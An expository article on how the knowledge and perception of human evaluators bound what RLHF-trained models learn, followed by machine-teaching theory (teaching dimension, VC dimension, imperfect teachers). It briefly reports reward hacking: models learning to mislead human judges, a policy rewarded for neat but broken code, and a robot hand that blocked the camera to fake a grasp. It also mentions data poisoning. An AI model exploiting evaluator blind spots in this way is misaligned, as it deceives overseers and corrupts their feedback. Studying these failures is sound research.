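# How the skill of human teachers bounds what feedback-trained models can learn

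## What a human teacher contributes when a model is trained on feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in building language models, trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. A teacher is any person or model that supplies the signals another model, the learner, trains on. The people who rate outputs in RLHF are evaluators, which are teachers who judge outputs instead of producing examples. Since the learner gets at least part of its standard of a good output from evaluators, it might be unable to learn anything that they cannot recognise, choose to ask about or put into a verdict.

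A user asks a learner that writes programs for code that works out how many days are left on a subscription. The learner writes two versions, and an evaluator has to say which is better. Version A is short and neat but crashes on 29 February. Version B is clumsy but works. The evaluator cannot tell from reading them which one works, and picks A because it looks more professional. The developers then train the learner on that verdict. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives nearly the same example, of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI assumes that such outputs have a quality someone could in theory know, even if the evaluator cannot see it at the time. The correct answer or true quality of an output is called the ground truth, whether or not the teacher knows it. Evaluators make similar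 mistakes in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that experienced student programmers misjudged 31.3% of a model's programs before any RLHF, even though they had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

### From a verdict to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training that starts with a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it gets. Developers first train this model on questions with good answers, until it answers questions itself. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the rest of the training into three steps, which developers usually repeat.

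Training begins with collecting feedback, the only step in which the human takes part. The learner produces outputs and evaluators judge them, often by choosing between two answers to the same request. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists numerical scores, corrections, advice on what to do next and comments in ordinary language. Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the output or pair of outputs being judged, and ε is random noise.

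Next the developers fit a reward model, a model that learns from the human judgements to score outputs in the evaluator's place. They need one because training calls for far more scores than they could afford to buy from people. It is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it put out a single number, r. To get from verdicts to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that an evaluator prefers output i to output j:

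$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If version A scores 2 and version B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that the evaluator will pick A, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores to keep the average penalty low across the evaluators' verdicts. The penalty for each verdict is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to it, which in this example is 0.31 if the evaluator picked A and 1.31 if the evaluator picked B.

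Suppose a hundred evaluators compare the two subscription programs and 73 prefer A, the one that crashes. The best fit puts A about one point above B. The fit would be the same if A were the better program and the other 27 evaluators had made a mistake, because the formula has no term for which program is actually better.

The last step trains the learner itself, called the policy. It generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the learner's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Evaluators see none of this unless the developers repeat the process. Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human approves of it, and what reward it receives in training. Training directly optimizes only the reward, so correctness and approval improve only to the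 extent that they correlate with it.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside early training on sample answers and a newer kind of training in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

### Knowing, choosing and expressing

The evaluator who picked version A lacked knowledge, but knowledge alone would not have been enough. An evaluator who understands leap years perfectly will teach the learner nothing about them if no pair on the screen involves a date. A schoolteacher would pick the examples personally, but in ordinary RLHF, what the evaluator judges depends mostly on the developers' choices and on what the learner happens to write. AISI raises the same problem from the human side, asking whether people who can question a model that knows more than they do ask the questions that would tell them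 most.

An evaluator also has to communicate what they know. Someone who can see that version A will crash, and on which line, can answer only "B" if the form has two buttons, so a great deal of information can be lost. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) compares kinds of feedback by how hard they make the learner's search. Suppose a teacher knows the code to a four-digit lock. If the teacher answers only "right" or "wrong", the learner may need 10,000 tries. If the teacher points to the first wrong digit, the learner needs at most 37, and if the teacher reads out the code, the learner needs one. Adding a confidence rating takes less effort than giving detailed feedback, and AISI asks whether giving hesitant verdicts less weight would improve training. An evaluator who chose by appearance, for instance, could mark the choice as a guess.

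### Three kinds of bound

"The teacher limits the learner" can mean several things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

A bound on what a model can learn from human feedback may concern how much feedback the learner needs to reach a given accuracy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) studies this question for reward models. Developers can overcome this kind of bound by collecting more feedback. An error floor is worse, because it is the error that remains however much feedback of a given kind they collect. A bound may also concern which targets are reachable. A target is the behaviour that training is meant to produce, and it is reachable if some feedback the teacher can give would lead the learner to it.

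Suppose, for example, that a learner has to write four kinds of program, and that each kind allows two methods, only one of which works. A target specifies the working method for each kind, so there are 16 possible targets. The learner accepts the teacher's verdicts without allowing for error and chooses the method that most of them favor.

A careless evaluator knows all four answers but clicks the wrong button 40% of the time, at random, so a single verdict is weak evidence. The majority of about 65 verdicts on the same kind of program is right about 95% of the time, and the error rate approaches zero as more verdicts are added. This evaluator's carelessness increases the number of verdicts needed but does not otherwise limit what the model can learn.

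A misinformed evaluator never misclicks but is sure that the wrong method is right for the fourth kind of program. The learner gets everything this person can teach from four verdicts. If the four kinds come up equally often, the learner then fails on a quarter of its programs, and it will still fail on a quarter after four thousand verdicts. It can still reach all 16 lists, because new verdicts will correct it once a colleague corrects the evaluator's belief.

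A short-sighted evaluator cannot distinguish the third and fourth kinds of program, so it gives both the same verdict. The learner therefore cannot learn 8 of the 16 lists, whatever the evaluator believes about the methods. If the same method works for both kinds, the learner can still get everything right, and the error floor is zero. Otherwise, a quarter of its programs will fail, even if the evaluator knows which method suits which kind.

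Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the general principle behind this last case as a lemma. An evaluator's verdict is a function g of what the evaluator perceives, so if two situations s and s′ produce the same perception P, they must receive the same verdict, g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). Casper and colleagues recount a practical example in which evaluators watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object because the evaluators could not distinguish this from reaching the object on the screen.

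Real error floors may be softer than the misinformed evaluator's. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models repeated training with an imperfect checker and divides the learner's errors into those the checker can detect, d, and those in its blind region, b. Each round removes a fraction c of the detectable errors, and a share γ of that improvement spills over to the blind ones:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - \gamma\,(d_t - d_{t+1})$$

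Eventually, the detectable errors disappear and the rate of blind errors settles at b₀ − γd₀. If the learner starts with 20% detectable errors and 10% blind errors, and γ = 0.1, that limit is 8%. The value of c affects only how quickly the learner reaches it. The model assumes that the blind region stays fixed and that the learner does not train on the errors the checker missed. If the learner does train on them, blind errors can become more common.

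### Capabilities, values and what the learner already had

A learner may get from feedback a capability, which is something it can do, or a value, which is something it is disposed to aim at. One can change without the other, as the verdict for version A illustrates. A learner that trains on many such verdicts may keep the ability to write version B but becomes less inclined to use it, because neat code now scores higher than working code.

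The distinction between capabilities and values also changes what it would mean for a model to surpass its teacher. A capability can be tested independently of the evaluator. For example, anyone can run the two programs on 29 February and see which one crashes. Whether a user would rather have fast code or readable code depends on the user. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey largely to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, and Casper and colleagues' notation starts with a human whose desires fit some reward function. Neither makes the human's verdicts infallible, and Casper and colleagues stress that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. But a person who disputes a verdict about values has no comparable test to settle it.

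Feedback can either teach a model something new or bring out knowledge it already has, which is called elicitation. Lambert gives an example of elicitation. A large base model asked to complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then continues at length about executive orders and calendar facts. The base model already has the fact, and after RLHF and the related stages, a model names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

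Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference between eliciting an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. They record the model's loss, in bits, on each training example when it first sees it, subtract the finished model's loss on fresh examples, and add up the differences. If the first losses are 2, 1 and 0.5 bits and the final loss is 0.5, the total is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2 bits. For a given gain, elicitation needs few bits and teaching needs many. Training on random labels gives a total of about zero, however long it lasts. A single example can help a great deal when the model only has to find out which of its abilities to use. For instance, "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all fair responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one sample answer may show which sort the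 questioner wants. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and reports that when the capability is already there, a few bits, in many cases from one example, can unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead examines how many parameters developers must adjust to recover the missing performance. Donoway and colleagues derive their results for supervised fine-tuning, where the model sees correct answers, and leave reinforcement learning to later work, so the figures do not carry over directly to RLHF.

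If RLHF were mostly elicitation, meaning that it drew out abilities the model already had, the teacher's ignorance would matter less than it seems to. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that uses no human labels and matches or exceeds human supervision on a variety of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. Lambert once described all post-training as elicitation, but now expects that view to hold only for recipes that use less computing power. Post-training accounted for about 5% of the total computing power used to train DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, and the amounts have grown a great deal since.

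### The claim that a learner cannot exceed its teacher

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human judgement of an AI system's actions usually sets "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover strategies that its human raters fail to appreciate. The simplest form of this thesis, that a learner cannot exceed its teacher, depends on several assumptions.

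The claim that a teacher's skill limits what a model can learn assumes that the teacher's feedback is the model's only source of information about the target. A model has another source if it learned the rules for leap years from its original training text, or if it can run its own program and see it crash. Silver and Sutton propose adding a source, in the form of rewards that come from the consequences of an action. People can still provide such rewards. For example, someone who has eaten a cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence of following the recipe, unlike an expert who judges the recipe in advance.

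*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models AI judges on the assumption that judging a piece of work takes as much skill as doing it. A judge with no answer key first works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and accepts the submitted answer if the two match. On a question with four options and c = 0.7, the judge would accept a right answer 70% of the time and any particular wrong answer 10% of the time. At c = 0.25, the rate for pure guessing, both figures are 25% and the verdict is worthless. There is some evidence that the two skills go together, at least in language models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on queries where it needed a user's feedback to correct its answer than on queries where it could correct its answer alone. Kaufmann and colleagues take nearly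 the opposite view of human evaluators, who they say need not be near-optimal at the task themselves. They see the difficulty of outdoing the teacher as a weakness of learning from demonstrations, where the human has to perform the task.

The thesis that a teacher's skill limits what a model can learn also requires the teacher's errors to survive training. The careless evaluator's errors do not survive, and the learner ends up right almost always even though each verdict is right only 60% of the time. The misinformed evaluator's errors survive if the learner copies the verdicts faithfully. It may not do so, since researchers have trained models on a weaker model's labels and found that they became more accurate than the weaker model.

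Finally, it treats the teacher's ability as fixed, as if the evaluator always worked alone, in the time available, with only the information on the screen. AISI's agenda is largely about improving that ability through AI assistants, discussion between raters, and debates between models. These methods are meant to break a judgement that people cannot make reliably into easier ones that they can.

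## The fewest examples a perfect teacher needs

Machine teaching is the study of teachers who already know the target and only have to convey it by choosing examples. These teachers don't have the limitations of the misinformed and short-sighted evaluators, so the main remaining question is how few examples they need.

The basic definitions come from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. Their learner has to sort items into positive and negative ones. A concept is one way of sorting all the items, and the learner starts with a concept class, a list of possible concepts that includes the target. An example is an item with its correct label. Each example rules out the concepts that give that item the opposite label, and the concepts that remain make up the version space. A teaching set is a set of examples that leaves only the target in the version space. The teaching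 dimension of a class C is the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest concept:

$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{T \in \mathcal{T}(c)} |T|$$

Here 𝒯(c) is the collection of all teaching sets for c. Suppose the items are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and each concept labels every number at or above some threshold as positive. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive, which rules out every other threshold. If no number is positive, the teacher needs only one example, showing that 10 is negative. The teaching dimension of this class is 2.

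A teaching set can be tiny compared with the number of rules the learner must choose among. Suppose that 100 yes-or-no features describe a program, and that a program is acceptable if it compiles, passes its tests and does not delete files. The learner knows only that each feature is required, forbidden or irrelevant, which allows 3¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Goldman and Kearns's method singles out the correct rule with five examples. The teacher first shows two acceptable programs that agree on the three relevant features and differ on the other 97, so the learner can tell that those 97 don't matter. The teacher then shows three unacceptable programs, each of which differs from the first program only in one relevant feature.

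A perfect teacher can do much less for the learner in the previous section, which had to find the working method for each of four kinds of program. The learner can't use a verdict on one kind to work out the method for another, so the teaching dimension is 4. The teacher can only avoid repeating kinds, whereas covering all four would take about 8.3 verdicts on average if they came up at random.

Even a teacher who knows the target may struggle to find its smallest teaching set. Each example eliminates some rival concepts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all of them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. A teacher who always picks the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

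### Random examples, questions and chosen examples

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, compare three ways of supplying examples to a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. If the examples arrive at random, n of them lie about 1/n apart, and the threshold could be anywhere between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, so the learner needs about 1,000 examples. If the learner can choose which points to ask about, it asks about the middle of the remaining interval each time, and ten questions narrow the interval to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.4 needs only two examples, such as 0.3995 (negative) and 0.4005 (positive).

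Two examples are still enough if the permitted error shrinks to one in a million. Without them, the learner would need about 20 questions or a million random examples. The two labels, one negative and one positive, carry almost no information on their own. The learner finds the threshold from the points the teacher chose, and a teacher who knew the threshold only to within 0.1 could not have placed them so close to it.

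To teach the threshold exactly, the examples must leave only one threshold in the version space. No finite set can do this, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two points, so the teaching dimension is infinite. But Liu and Zhu (2016), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that a support vector machine (SVM), which puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides, would learn 0.4 exactly from the same two points. The number of examples needed therefore depends on how the learner picks among the concepts that fit.

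### Teaching dimension and VC dimension

The usual measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of items if it contains a concept for every way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold makes the lower point positive and the higher one negative. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. To learn a class of VC dimension d with an error of at most ε, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples.

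A teacher can need far fewer examples than the VC dimension of the class. Zhu and colleagues consider an SVM learning a flat boundary, or hyperplane, in d dimensions, a class with VC dimension d + 1. The teacher needs only two examples, placed so that the target boundary cuts the line between them in half at a right angle. In 1,000 dimensions that is 2 against 1,001, although the comparison depends on the SVM's rule of choosing the widest margin. Goldman and Kearns found a gap that does not depend on such a rule. For example, a class could contain 1,024 numbered concepts, each with a marker item that it alone labels positive. Each concept also labels ten further items, shared by all the concepts, with its number in binary. The class shatters those ten items, so its VC dimension is 10, but the teacher can identify any concept with one example by showing its marker.

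Teaching can also be far harder. Suppose that at most one line in a 100-line program has a bug. The concepts are "line 1 has the bug", "line 2 has the bug" and so on, plus the empty concept, "no line has a bug". The VC dimension is 1, because no concept labels two lines as buggy. A teacher can convey any of the first 100 concepts by pointing to the buggy line. To convey that there is no bug, the teacher has to go through all 100 lines, since any line left out could still have the bug. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, the highest possible for a class of 101 concepts, because one example is always enough to rule out each of the other 100.

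In *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching*, Balbach and Zeugmann treat this class as evidence that the teaching dimension can be a poor guide to difficulty. The 101 concepts need only 200/101, or about 1.98, examples on average. Goldman and Kearns noticed that a single concept causes the difficulty. If the learner knows in advance that there is a bug, the teaching dimension falls from 100 to 1. They proved that the same is true of every class whose teaching dimension is as high as it can be.

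### Learners that expect helpful examples

A person reviewing the program with a competent colleague would not need to hear about all 100 lines, because they could infer that the colleague would have pointed out any bug they found. The classic model excludes this inference because a teaching set must work for every learner that chooses a concept consistent with the examples, including one that assumes nothing about the teacher.

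Recursive teaching allows the inference. The teacher and learner share an ordering of the concepts, and the examples for each concept only have to distinguish it from later ones. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any concept needs under the best ordering. In the bug class, the 100 concepts with a bug go first, and each needs one example, the buggy line. "No bug" comes last and needs no examples, because no concepts come after it. The number of examples needed for the class therefore falls from 100 to 1.

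Preference-based teaching describes the same thing from the learner's side. The learner ranks the concepts and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. If "no bug" ranks highest, the learner keeps that answer until the teacher shows a bug. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* that the two models require the same number of examples for any finite class of concepts.

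The saving depends on the teacher being helpful. If the examples are random and the first one shows that line 7 is fine, a learner with this ranking settles on "no bug". If there is a bug, the learner stays wrong until the buggy line happens to come up.

If teacher and learner can share an ordering, they might also share a code. For example, they could number the concepts and the items, and let item 40 stand for concept 40 whatever the item's label. Researchers usually exclude such collusion with a condition from Goldman and Mathias, which says that once the learner has settled on a concept, further examples that fit it must not make the learner switch to another. Among models that meet this condition and give the learner all the examples at once, non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples. It requires only that no two concepts clash, where two concepts clash if each fits the examples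 used to teach the other.

Non-clashing teaching can be surprisingly cheap. Take just two kinds of program, with methods A and B for each, so that the possible targets are AA, AB, BB and BA. The teacher conveys them with one example each:

- AA: "A works for the first kind"
- AB: "B works for the second kind"
- BB: "B works for the first kind"
- BA: "A works for the second kind"

The example for AA also fits AB, but the example for AB does not fit AA, so the two do not clash. The same is true of every other pair. The learner gets two facts from one example because it knows the scheme. When applied to two pairs of kinds, the scheme teaches the four-kind target with two examples instead of four. Many people will see this as a code, even though it passes the formal test. Balbach and Zeugmann acknowledge that no definition of a coding trick is generally accepted.

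| Class | VC dimension | Classic teaching | Recursive teaching | Non-clashing teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working methods for four kinds of program | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| At most one bug in 100 lines | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024 concepts with markers | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warmuth's class (described below) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

### How far VC dimension limits the number of examples

VC dimension puts no limit on the classic teaching dimension, as the bug class shows, but it does limit the recursive teaching dimension. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) found in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* that the recursive teaching dimension is no higher than the VC dimension for many natural classes, including every class of VC dimension 1.

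Warmuth's class is the smallest exception. It has ten concepts over five items arranged in a circle. Five of the concepts label two neighbouring items positive, and the other five label two neighbours and the item opposite them positive. Any two labels that fit one concept also fit another, so no concept has a teaching set of two. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 3, while the VC dimension is 2. Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, reported that no known class had a ratio above 3/2, and asked whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most some constant times the VC dimension. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2016), in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes*, found a class with a ratio above 3/2 and also lowered the upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension.

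*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes a halving argument that gives the simplest upper bound. An item on which the concepts disagree splits them into two groups, and keeping the smaller group removes at least half of the concepts. After at most log₂|C| such examples, only one concept is left, and those examples are its teaching set. That concept goes first in the order, and the process is repeated on the rest of the class. This bound grows with the size of the class. Chen and colleagues found the first bound that depends only on the VC dimension d, but it was exponential in d. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reduced it to a constant times d².

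That quadratic bound, which Mansouri and colleagues cited in 2019, is still the best known for recursive teaching. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, call finding a linear bound "a big open problem". The better results since 2017 are for other models. Mansouri and colleagues found a linear bound for learners that receive examples one at a time and whose ranking may change with their current guess and version space. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *On Batch Teaching with Sample Complexity Bounded by VCD*, went further with a model in which the teacher hands over all the examples at once and never needs more than d examples. For each concept, the model starts with every item, labelled as that concept labels it, then repeatedly shrinks this set to a subset that no other concept's previous set contains. Its guard against coding is weaker, because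 it drops Goldman and Mathias's condition and requires instead that removing concepts or adding items never makes teaching harder, and that no concept's teaching set contains another's.

Non-clashing teaching also has a quadratic bound, and researchers suspect that the true limit is d. Liu and Li announced a proof in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026), but it has a gap. It assumes that some set of d examples always fits exactly one concept, which is false for Warmuth's class. Khazaliya and Kuske still describe the general question as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026). They settled it for one family of concept classes, where two examples are always enough. In this family, the items are the points of a network drawn without crossing lines, and each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours.

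A teacher may also have to work with whatever examples are at hand. In sample compression, which is close to this situation, one party receives a labelled sample and passes on a few of its examples, perhaps with some extra bits, and the other has to recover every label in the sample. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves that a constant times d² log² d examples are enough, where the previous general bound was exponential in d. An AI system at Google found the proof autonomously. The party choosing the examples needs only the labels in the sample and doesn't have to know the target, but the other party is certain to be right only about the sample.

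All these models except sample compression require the learner to identify the target exactly, which may be more than a language model needs to do. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) extends teaching dimension to learners that only have to generate valid strings from a language. If the collection of possible languages is finite, one example is always enough.

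### Teaching a particular learner

Most learners in practice do not keep a version space. They adjust parameters to minimize a penalty, and a teacher who knows the procedure can plan for it. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimisation inside another. The teacher picks a training set D to solve

$$\min_{D,\hat\theta}\ \lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2+\eta\,|D| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y,\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

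The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary machine learning. The learner finds parameters θ̂ that fit the examples, as measured by the loss ℓ, while a penalty of strength λ keeps the parameters small. In the outer problem, the teacher balances the distance between θ̂ and the target θ* against the number of examples, with η as the weight on each example. The classic teaching dimension is a special case in which the learner keeps a version space and the teacher tolerates no error and minimizes only the number of examples.

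Zhu and colleagues compare this to sending a message through a fixed decoder. The target is the message, the learning algorithm is the decoder, and the teacher looks for the shortest training set that decodes to the target. The best training set may then contain false examples.

Ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing steep slopes, is a simple case. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the line y = 2x, so that the target slope is 2. Given one example (x, y), the learner arrives at the slope

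$$\hat\theta=\frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}$$

With x = 1 and λ = 0.5, the learned slope is y/1.5. The true label is 2, because the point (1, 2) lies on the target line, but training on it gives a slope of only 1.33. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher has to give the label 3. In general, the teacher should give the label θ\*x + λθ\*/x, where the second term cancels the shrinkage caused by the penalty. Liu and Zhu proved that one such example is enough for any nonzero target in ridge regression without an offset, in any number of dimensions.

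An honest teacher could get close by using more examples or better ones. The learner reaches a slope of 1.99, just short of 2, from either a hundred copies of (1, 2) or the single honest example (10, 20). RLHF usually penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, so accurate verdicts could also leave it short of their target. Liu and Zhu's results cover only linear learners, though, and do not show which verdicts would make up for the penalty in a language model.

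The number of examples needed also depends on what the teacher wants to teach. For an SVM without an offset, Liu and Zhu show that teaching the exact parameters takes λ‖θ\*‖² examples, rounded up. With λ = 0.5 and a target vector of length 4, that is eight examples. If only the boundary matters, one example is enough, because every positive multiple of the target vector gives the same boundary.

### What the minimum assumes

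A teaching dimension is the number of examples needed in the best case, when the teacher knows the target, knows how the learner works and can choose any example. In the classic model, the teacher can know less about the learner, but still has to know the concept class and that the learner will choose a concept consistent with the examples.

A teacher can know the target without being able to state it. Zhu and colleagues describe someone who wants to extract certain information from web documents. This person recognizes the information on sight and can pick out good examples, but could not write the rule for a machine. Many evaluators may be in that position, but in RLHF they usually don't choose the examples. Zhu and colleagues expect a person who can pick or write an optimal set of documents to train a text classifier far faster than one who only labels the documents the learner asks about.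 Goldman and Kearns proved that a learner that asks for labels cannot identify every target with fewer questions than the teaching dimension. That minimum therefore also applies to evaluators who only answer questions, and they may need to answer many more, as in the threshold example.

These results give the number of examples needed to teach a target, whether or not the target is correct. A teacher who believes the threshold is 0.5 when it is really 0.4 will teach 0.5 with two well-placed examples. Zhu and colleagues use the same equations for data poisoning, in which the attacker is a perfect teacher who alters training data so that a model learns a harmful θ\*.

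The teacher in teaching theory supplies either correct labels or labels deliberately adjusted to the learner, and never has to guess. The theory therefore gives no upper limit on what a learner can learn from an ignorant teacher.

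## Teachers with incomplete knowledge, and how people choose examples

A teacher can be wrong about the task or wrong about the learner. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how much each kind of mistake impairs teaching. Its motivating example is a computer program that teaches people to identify animals, but the mathematics does not depend on whether the human is the teacher or the learner.

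Their learner chooses among a list of rules for labelling items and keeps a score for each rule. An example that contradicts a rule multiplies its score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After a set of examples S, the score of rule h is

$$Q(h\mid S)=Q_0(h)\,(1-\eta)^{m}$$

where Q₀(h) is the starting score and m is the number of examples in S that contradict h. If η = 1, a single contradiction eliminates a rule, as in the classic model. If η = 0.5, it only halves the score. The learner labels items by picking a rule at random, in proportion to the scores.

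The teacher looks for the smallest set of examples that reduces the learner's error to a target ε. To find it, the teacher needs to know the learner's starting scores, the learning rate, the correct labels, and the features the learner uses to describe each item. Devidze and colleagues let the teacher be wrong about one of these at a time.

### Mistakes about the learner

A mistake about the starting scores does little harm. If the teacher's estimate of every score lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value, then

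$$\text{learner's error}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}$$

If both deltas are 0.2, the error is at most 1.5ε, so a teacher aiming for 1% error gets at most 1.5%. The increase is small because each example changes the true score and the teacher's estimate by the same factor.

The effect of a mistake about the learning rate, η, grows with every example. Suppose the learner has only two rules, one right about every item and the other wrong about every item, and starts out favouring the wrong one by 1,049 to 1. The teacher wants to bring those odds down to about 1 in 1,000. Believing that η is 0.75, the teacher expects each example to cut the odds to a quarter, so stops after ten. But η is 0.5, so each example only halves the odds. They end up about even, and the learner is still wrong about half the time. If the starting odds had been a billion to one, the same teacher would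 have stopped after 20 examples with the learner wrong 99.9% of the time. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any overestimate of the learning rate, however slight, there is some task on which the learner ends with an error of at least 1/2.

A teacher who underestimates the learning rate wastes examples. If η is 0.75 but the teacher assumes 0.5, the first learner gets 20 examples when 10 would have been enough.

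Ten more examples would have brought the first learner to the target, but the teacher stopped too early. None of this amounts to an error floor. In simulations by Devidze and colleagues, stopping at the wrong point did more harm than choosing the wrong examples. They recommend that the teacher measure the learner's real progress and stop only when the learner has reached the target.

### Mistakes about the task

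Watching the learner doesn't help a teacher who has the wrong target. Devidze and colleagues consider a teacher who knows the ground truth for only a random sample of items, picks the rule that fits the sample best, and teaches that. If the sample misleads the teacher about any rule's error by at most δ₂, then

$$\text{learner's error}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon\,Q_{\max}+\delta_2}{Q_0(h^*)}$$

where h\* is the correct rule and Q_max is the highest starting score. This guarantee can be very weak. For a learner that starts with 67 equally likely rules, it comes to ε + 67δ₂, so a teacher whose estimates are off by a single percentage point can promise only that the error will stay below about 67%. The simulations went much better than that. They used 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 rules, and the teaching held up even when the teacher had labels for only half the images.

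Missing labels can also make teaching slower. In one of the paper's illustrations, two examples close to the boundary are enough to teach the rule, but a teacher who has no labels for those two needs six others.

The last gap arises when the teacher and the learner describe an item with different features. An example that contradicts a rule in the teacher's description may then fit it in the learner's. The limit on the error has the same form as for missing labels, but Devidze and colleagues divide it by (1 − η) once for each example on which a rule's answer might change between the two descriptions. With η = 0.5, every such example doubles the limit. The proof assumes that some rule fits the teacher's description perfectly.

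In both cases, δ₂ stays in the formula no matter how small the teacher makes ε. More teaching cannot remove it, but more labels or better features could.

### When the learner cannot see what matters

The learner may lack a feature altogether. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, studied a learner that watches a teacher act and copies what it can observe. In their simplest example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy is to go to the right-hand end and then step back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. The learner, however, can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. It sees that the teacher avoids the middle, but it could do that equally well by stepping back and forth between the two left-hand cells, which earns −0.75 per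 step.

A teacher who knows about the problem should demonstrate a policy that is worse than the best one. If the teacher steps back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, which earns 0.25, the learner may use the cell to the left instead, but then it loses only 0.25 per step.

Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk to measure how much can go wrong in this way. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector w\* of length 1, and use a matrix A for what the learner sees:

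$$\rho(A;w^*)=\max_{Av=0,\ \lVert v\rVert\le 1}\langle w^*,v\rangle$$

The vector v stands for a change in behaviour that the learner cannot detect, so ρ is the most reward that an undetectable change of size 1 can gain or lose. In the five-cell example, the only cell the learner recognises carries no reward, so ρ is 1, its maximum. It would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the right-hand end, and to 0.45 if it could recognise both ends. When the learner can detect no difference between its behaviour and the teacher's, their rewards differ by at most ρ times the distance between their behaviours, measured by how often each encounters each feature.

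More demonstrations do not lower ρ, so ρ limits which targets the learner can reach. Haug and colleagues propose teaching the learner features, for example by adding a sensor to a robot or telling a person about something they had overlooked. They simulated this on grids with 100 regions and 70 features that the teacher could explain. A teacher who always chose the feature that lowered ρ the most did much better than one who chose at random, and nearly as well as one who first simulated the learner's response to every remaining feature.

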